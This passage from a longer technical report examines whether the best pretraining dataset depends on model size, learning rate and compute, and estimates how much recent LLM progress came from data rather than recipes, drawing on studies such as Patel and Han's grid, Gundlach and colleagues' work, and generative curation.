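| Heavy (also removes offensive pages, malformed text and pages with low PageRank) | 210 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

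The heavily filtered dataset starts with a coefficient seven times smaller, but the lightly filtered one catches up because its data term shrinks faster as tokens are added. Ten times as many tokens multiply the data term by 10^−0.16 = 0.69 for the heavily filtered dataset and by 0.59 for the lightly filtered one. With these values, the curves cross at a few trillion tokens, more than ten times the size of the largest run, and rounding in the exponents alone could move the crossing several-fold. Many of the crossings in this study are extrapolations like this one, so they are weaker evidence than the reversal that Goyal and colleagues observed in actual training runs.

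The best dataset also depended on whether the limit was the amount of data or the size of the model. On the fitted curves, a version of the data without exact duplicates has the lowest loss of five filtered datasets at any realistic number of tokens. If the limit is model size, between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, a version filtered only for perplexity and offensive pages does better. The fits may not have separated the data term cleanly from the model term, so I trust the direction of this result more than the numbers.

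Ardalani and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. At the compute used to train Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best number of parameters varied between datasets by a factor of up to 14 and the best number of tokens by up to 13, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters varied by up to 182. DCLM fixes this ratio at 20 for four of its five scales and 40 for the other, so it may test some datasets at a model size that suits them badly. The variation in the best ratio is the strongest support for co-design in Ardalani and colleagues' study, though it rests on the same extrapolated fits.

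### Small test runs and the learning rate

Wang and colleagues studied proxy models, the small models that data teams use to predict which dataset will be best for a large model. In one experiment, they trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM's dataset and on a version with stricter deduplication. DCLM's dataset gave lower loss and higher benchmark scores at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at a slightly higher rate. A practitioner might reasonably choose either rate.

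They explain this by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate and g the gradient (the direction in which the training data pushes the parameters), the validation loss changes by about

−η × (g_val · g) + ½ × η² × (gᵀHg)

The first term measures how well the gradient on the training data aligns with g_val, the gradient on the validation data. The second measures the harm from overshooting, which depends on H, the curvature of the validation loss. At a very low learning rate, η² is negligible, so only the first term matters. At higher rates, a dataset with a well-aligned gradient can do worse than another because its steps overshoot.

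Suppose dataset A has an agreement of 1.0 and a curvature value of 4, and dataset B has an agreement of 0.8 and a curvature value of 1. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B by 0.0080. At η = 0.2, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14.

Wang and colleagues propose training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ for language models instead of about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The one-step argument explains why this makes rankings more consistent, but it doesn't show that the consistent ranking is right. In the example, a very low rate favours A, but B does better with the best possible single step, which lowers the loss by 0.32 with B and by 0.125 with A. So the claim that low rates reveal which dataset is best after tuning needs other evidence.

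Part of that evidence is a theorem about random feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values. It shows that if such a network is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, training it on two datasets will very probably rank them the same way an infinitely wide network would. The proof assumes that the infinitely wide network could learn the task perfectly and that the labels have no noise, which is an awkward assumption for a theory about data quality. Random feature models also differ from transformers, in which every layer is trained.

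The experiments are more convincing. Wang and colleagues prepared 23 datasets:

- ten mixtures of sources from the Pile, an older public text collection
- C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline
- six mixtures of better and worse web text
- four versions of DCLM-Baseline with different deduplication settings

The researchers ranked these datasets with three proxy models of 70 million to 125 million parameters and compared the results with larger models of up to 1 billion parameters. They tuned the larger models' settings separately for each dataset. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

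All three proxies had a rank correlation with the tuned larger model below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones. A team that followed the top choices of the proxies trained at standard rates could get a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than necessary, which lowers the typical probability the model gives to the correct token by about 22%.

These figures use loss on the Pile's validation text, and ten of the 23 datasets are mixtures from the Pile. At a very low learning rate, a proxy mostly measures how closely the training text resembles the validation text, so this test may make the method look better than it is. But low learning rates also improved the rankings on question-answering benchmarks. The experiments leave out repeated data, and their largest models are far smaller than commercial ones.

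### When new data changes the best model

Co-design also implies that changing the data can change which model is best. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of language model. An ordinary, autoregressive model learns to predict each token from those before it. A diffusion model learns to restore tokens hidden at random, so each pass over a text gives it different tokens to restore.

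Ni and colleagues trained an autoregressive model and a diffusion model, each with 1 billion parameters, on 96 billion tokens. They varied how many of those tokens were distinct, from 0.5 billion to all 96 billion. The autoregressive model did better when distinct text was plentiful. With only 0.5 to 1.5 billion distinct tokens, the diffusion model started behind but overtook it during training. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens roughly matched an autoregressive one trained on 1.5 billion.

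The best model size also changed. On 1 billion distinct tokens repeated 96 times, increasing the size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters made the autoregressive models worse and the diffusion models better.

To gain its advantage, the diffusion model needs roughly a hundred times as much training as the autoregressive model needs to reach its best performance. When Ni and colleagues repeated 1 billion tokens 480 times, the diffusion model reached 56% on HellaSwag, against 41% for the autoregressive model. A contest that rewards fast training on fixed data, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, would therefore favour the autoregressive design, while one with little text and ample compute could favour diffusion.

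### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Datasets | What changed | Measure | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 10 | Model size | Accuracy | Mostly stable |
| *FLUX* | 3 | Model size | Accuracy | Stable on average |
| Wu and colleagues | 7 | Model size | Accuracy | Roughly stable |
| Goyal and colleagues | Filters of varying strictness | Training length | Accuracy | Reverses |
| Ardalani and colleagues | 23 | Model size and tokens | Loss | Changes, partly by extrapolation |
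| Wang and colleagues | 23 | Model size, learning rate and tuning | Mainly loss | Unstable at standard rates |

Much of the disagreement comes from how similar the datasets are. C4 and DCLM-Baseline differ by four to six points in Li and colleagues' tests, so only a drastic change of recipe would reverse their order. Wang and colleagues, however, included four versions of the same dataset. Suppose a new recipe shifts each dataset's score at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two datasets 4 points apart would swap places in about 1 in 400 cases, and two half a point apart would swap in more than a third. A large set of near-identical datasets will therefore show many reversals, most of which make little difference to the score.

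Loss and accuracy can also rank the same data differently. When Ni and colleagues trained on text of low, medium and high quality, benchmark scores rose with quality, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. It can become overconfident, which raises its loss, while still getting better at telling the answers apart. Findings about loss therefore may not hold for the accuracy scores that competitions use.

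Repetition explains the reversal that Goyal and colleagues found. Their filtered set had 12.8 million pairs, and the model trained on it dozens of times. DCLM's pools are large enough that contestants can mostly avoid repeating text, so its correlations provide little evidence about what happens when a developer runs out of good data.

The last difference is whether researchers tuned the recipe for each dataset. Li and colleagues used a fixed recipe at each scale, and a dataset that suits that recipe can perform best at every size. The correlation between sizes would then be high even if another dataset would perform best after tuning. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of DataDecide, a public suite of models trained on 25 text collections with one configuration. Li and colleagues partly address it by testing five settings, but only for three datasets that are far apart.

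Small runs are more reliable for rejecting poor datasets than for picking the best one. In Wu and colleagues' transfer test, the three subsets that scored highest at 1.5 billion parameters included the best one at 7 billion, so retesting all three at that size would have found it. Tuning the learning rate for every dataset takes much more compute. Trying ten learning rates on each of 23 datasets takes 230 runs, or about 6,000 H100-hours at DCLM's smallest scale and 850,000 at 7B-1x. Tuning only three finalists at 7B-1x would take 111,000.

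## How much recent progress came from data

A data competition or a speedrun changes either the data or the model while holding the other fixed, so neither shows how to divide the credit for several years of progress between them. Benchmark points are also a poor unit for this comparison, because a four-point gain can be easy on one part of the scale and very hard on another. Researchers therefore measure each improvement by how much more training compute the old method would have needed to produce the same gain.

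### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match it. To measure it, researchers train models with both methods at several compute budgets and plot score against compute for each. They choose a budget for the old method, note its score, and find the budget at which the new method reaches the same score. The gain is the old method's budget divided by the new method's.

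Here is an invented example:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 40 | 42 |
| 10¹⁸ | 44 | 48 |
| 10¹⁹ | 48 | 54 |

The old method needs 10¹⁹ operations to score 48 and the new one needs 10¹⁸, so the gain is a factor of 10. The old method scores 44 at 10¹⁸ operations, and the new one reaches 44 at about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ (assuming straight lines between the points on a logarithmic scale), so the gain at that score is only a factor of 4.6. On these curves, a one-point error in a score changes the gain by a factor of about 1.5.

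The gain from a new method can change with the compute budget, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f(C). Training with the new method on C / f(C) operations gives the same performance as training with the old method on C operations. Many published figures give f at a single budget, and applying them to a run a million times larger assumes that f is constant.

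### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han used this unit in September 2026 to compare progress on data with progress on models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text dataset. For 2019 they chose GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For 2025 they chose OLMo 2's recipe and UltraFineWeb. OLMo 2's recipe has a different optimizer from GPT-2's and many small changes to the architecture. UltraFineWeb selects text from scrapes of the whole web, using a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

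They trained combinations of these recipes and datasets from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At each budget they tried models of different sizes and used the loss on held-out text from the same dataset to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer. They tuned the learning rate for a few model sizes and fitted a formula for the rest, except for OLMo 2, which comes with its own settings.

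Loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset resembled that text, so Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. Gains of this kind multiply, so the natural way to share out the credit is by logarithms:

ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) = 2.48 / 3.79 ≈ 66%

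On this measure, data accounts for about two-thirds of the progress.

Patel and Han also ran all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset once each at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. They fitted a model in which each score is an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset, and it explained 88% of the variance. The other 12% combines interaction and noise. They conclude that the gains from data and from recipes are mostly independent.

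The gains look less independent when measured in compute. Going from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair gave a joint gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 12.0 × 3.7 = 44. One possible reason is that the new pair needs only about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations to match the old pair's score at 10¹⁹, and better recipes may help less in such a small run.

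The split then depends on which change comes first, as in the invented grid with the interaction. If the data comes first, it gets a factor of 12.0 and the recipe gets about 1.25, so the data's share is 92%. If the recipe comes first, it gets 3.7 and the data gets about 4, so the data's share is 52%. The average is 72%. Data has the larger share in either order, but the gap between the two results makes "two-thirds" a rough estimate.

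The figure for progress on data also depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, scored much worse than models trained on the older and smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the tests, which use ordinary English prose, so training on patents does little to raise scores. Coding tests might have reversed the order and changed the figure.

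### From 10¹⁹ FLOPs to the frontier

Patel and Han's largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOPs, is half that of DCLM's smallest scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, it trains a model with about 290 million parameters on about 5.8 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, or 3.6 million times as much. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That limit is ten million times Patel and Han's largest budget.

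Patel and Han give several reasons why data might matter less at that size. A small model has little capacity, so choosing its text carefully helps, while a large one can learn from the good parts of a lot of mediocre text. Companies also train their models on up to 100 times as many tokens as would be best for the training budget alone, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Training for that long on a strictly filtered dataset would mean repeating it dozens of times.

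Their method also leaves out much of the purpose of model research. It doesn't count changes whose main benefit is to make larger runs possible, or changes that make the finished model more efficient to run. Multi-query attention, which lets parts of the network share stored results, is a change of the second kind. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates its training gain as a factor of 1, meaning no gain, and the Transformer's as a factor of 10 to 50 for large runs.

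Other omissions make the data look less important than it is. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, writing by human experts or new sources, and most of their datasets are selections from the same web archive. They also compared the datasets in training runs short enough to use OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens without repeating any. A run of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3.1's, would take almost 1,700 passes over OpenWebText. Having more pages must matter more as runs grow, even if picking better pages matters less. For this reason, Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at some point.

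So the two-thirds figure could be too high or too low for a frontier model, and we can't tell which from this experiment. It is still the best controlled evidence available, because it varies both axes of the grid while using the same tests and counting compute the same way.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues looked at a different period, 2012 to 2023, and tried to identify which inventions had produced the efficiency gain from algorithms. An earlier estimate had put that gain at a factor of 22,000.

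They began with a small Transformer, changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer, the normalization or the way the model encodes the position of each word, and measured the compute needed to reach a set validation loss. Most of the changes reduced the compute by a factor of less than 2. Together with the switch to the Transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, about a third of the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han's experiment had a similar result.

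The next experiment compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. From every loss they subtracted 1.9, the part they estimated no amount of training would remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reduce the remaining loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. The gap widens as the models improve, which makes the Transformer a scale-dependent innovation.

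By contrast, a modern Transformer's advantage over one without four of the improvements made since 2017 was roughly the same at every size they tried.

The third part is a calculation. Before the Chinchilla result, developers followed an earlier rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens, which was nearly right for small runs and increasingly wrong for large ones. Correcting it is worth a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the level Gundlach and colleagues take for 2023. At that budget the gains over the LSTM come out as follows:

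| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between parameters and tokens | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything that doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, but the figure of 352 is an extrapolation. A Transformer with 29 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the fitted curves have to hold over another factor of 100,000 in operations. An earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current one. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, since almost nobody has worked out how to scale LSTMs.

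Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that scale-dependence distorts companies' own figures much. He guesses that they compare new methods with recent ones every few months, so the compute budget hardly changes. Scale-dependence matters more in a comparison with an LSTM from 2012. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If developers keep enlarging these models, their advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2.

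This weakens Patel and Han's result less than it might seem. Their period begins in 2019, when the standard recipe was already a Transformer, so it excludes the largest item in the table. They also looked for the best model size at every budget, which gave the 2019 recipe the benefit of a lesson that developers learned only in 2022. That leaves the factor of 2.6 from changes that don't depend on scale, which is close to Patel and Han's 3.7 for recipes, though the two lists of changes differ.

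At large scale, the Chinchilla correction would reduce the data's share of the credit to about half. Multiplying Patel and Han's 3.7 for recipes by the 3.7 for the correction gives 13.7, slightly more than the 12.0 for data. The calculation is rough, because it combines a gain in loss at 10²² FLOPs with gains in test scores at 10¹⁹ and assumes that the data gain stays at 12.0 over that range.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. Their measure, loss on a given body of text, cannot easily compare models trained on different text. They cite an estimate from the literature that better data is worth a factor of 3 at most, call it highly uncertain, and leave it out of their total. The gains they explain fall short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and data selection is one of several candidates for the difference. Fogelson, a co-author, has since written that they do not claim data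 must account for the difference. He also pointed out that they calculated their gains from loss, whose relationship to performance on real tasks is poorly understood.

### What "algorithmic progress" includes

Most published estimates of algorithmic progress cannot settle how much came from data, because they treat everything except compute as algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting the equation

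score = σ( α × (capability − difficulty) )

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Using this scale, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The calculation does not separate the effect of a better optimizer from the effect of better text.

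Forecasters split AI progress into compute and a remainder they call algorithmic. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues that this remainder is mostly data. He acknowledged in August 2025 that architecture and optimizers such as Muon had begun to contribute more than in 2022–2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer because most of it could come from data quality.

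The estimates also cover different kinds of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts the usual figure of about 3× a year, for training on text alone up to 2023, with 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The higher figure is based on the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and it includes later stages of training. Part of it may come directly from data, since developers who are catching up can train on text written by stronger models. Patel and Han's joint figure of 1.57× a year is lower than all of these, which they attribute partly to their small scale.

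Statements from companies have the same ambiguity. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026, presents Anthropic's record of loss in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He compared algorithmic progress only with compute, so a better-filtered dataset would presumably count as algorithmic. The distinction between data and algorithms hardly matters for the question he was discussing, which was whether loss could serve as a limit on how fast companies advance.

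OpenAI had published its own record of pretraining loss a month earlier. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. The acceleration came after the period that Patel and Han studied. The curve alone doesn't show whether compute, recipes or data caused it. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so training on more or better code would lower it even if nothing else improved.

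### Curation by language model

The most recent large gain from data came in December 2026. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) uses a language model both to extract the text from a web page and to decide whether to keep it, which are usually separate steps. The model gets the page's raw code and a written description of useful training data, and either turns the page into clean text or discards it.

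From the same pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Liang trained models of 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on each dataset. On two sets of tests, the models trained on the new text needed up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte than those trained on either of the others. Bits per byte measures loss as the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, and it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. With the largest reduction, a file that a baseline model could compress to 100 megabytes would compress to about 87.

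A rough conversion gives a sense of the size. Gundlach and colleagues found that their small Transformers' loss, above its floor, fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.093. If the whole loss followed that rule, a cut of 12.9% would take

(1 / 0.871)^(1/0.093) ≈ 4.4

times as much compute. The true figure could be larger, because the floor does not shrink, so the rest of the loss has to fall by more than 12.9%. But 12.9% is also the best result of several, and a lower loss does not always mean better answers.

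Running a large model over every web page would take a lot of compute, so Liang trained three much smaller models to imitate it: a fastText classifier like DCLM's and networks with 26 million and 68 million parameters. They agreed with the large model on 94.6% of decisions about what to keep. Surprisingly, the text they kept was better than the large model's, reducing the best loss by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger sizes. In DCLM, fastText also beat a language model that judged each document.

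Liang used the small models to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. That is enough for a training run as long as Llama 3.1's without repeating any data, so the main objection to strict filtering, that it leaves too little data for long runs, does not apply here.

### Data or algorithm

Generative curation is data work by the grid's definition, since it changes the training set and leaves the training code unchanged. It is also an algorithm that anyone can run on next year's web pages. Patel and Han would count its gain as data progress, and Ho and colleagues' method would count it as algorithmic efficiency. The two kinds of estimate overlap, so it makes no sense to add them or to compare them as if they were separate.

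The choice of label matters more for forecasts. If most of the gain comes from a stock of good pages, it should run out, as Patel and Han warn, because nobody is producing another body of text as large as the web. If it comes from methods, it can continue as long as the methods improve, and curation by language model improves when language models do. Liang's 13.5-fold increase in usable tokens from the same pages suggests that the stock was much larger than it appeared after DCLM's filtering, though it doesn't show how much is left.

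A large part of data work is also easy to automate. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that past improvements in datasets look like the kind that automated researchers could find by changing the data, training a model, and checking the score. The team behind Marin, an open project to train language models, already works in roughly this way. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team sorted text from 152 public datasets into 200 buckets, by 40 topics and five levels of quality. They ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the mixture. They then used its predictions to guide how often the large model would see each bucket.

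It is unclear whether curriculum learning, which sets the order of the training examples, counts as improving the data. In *Generative Curriculum Learning*, Maini (2026) found that one such method raised scores by 6 percentage points on one dataset and lowered them by 6 on another. Maini then generated data meant to be ordered, by rewriting mathematics problems at the level of each school grade from 1 to 7. Training on these problems in grade order beat training on them in random order by 3 to 6 points.

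Both runs in that comparison used identical data, so the difference between them came from the training procedure. But the procedure worked reliably only on data written for it. This is a positive interaction, so the gain doesn't belong to either column of the grid alone.

### After pretraining

All of these measurements concern pretraining, but much of the recent progress came from later training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The two models are 0.74 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals about sixteen months of progress. Patel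 and Han acknowledge that so much of the last two years' gains came from this later stage that pretraining is no longer the most important part of the question.

Beren thinks this was substantially a data breakthrough, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. Suppose a model tries each problem 16 times. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each try, it will succeed at least once on about one problem in 600 and learn almost nothing. If better pretraining has raised the chance to 1 in 8, it will succeed at least once on 88% of the problems, and the same algorithm will be effective.

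Nobody has published an experiment like Patel and Han's for reinforcement learning, and it would be harder to design. Pretraining text stays the same whichever recipe is used, but in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts are most of the training data, so changing the algorithm also changes the data. An experimenter could hold the tasks and grading fixed and vary the algorithm, then do the reverse. The starting model would have to be a third variable, because tasks of the right difficulty for one model may be too easy for the next.
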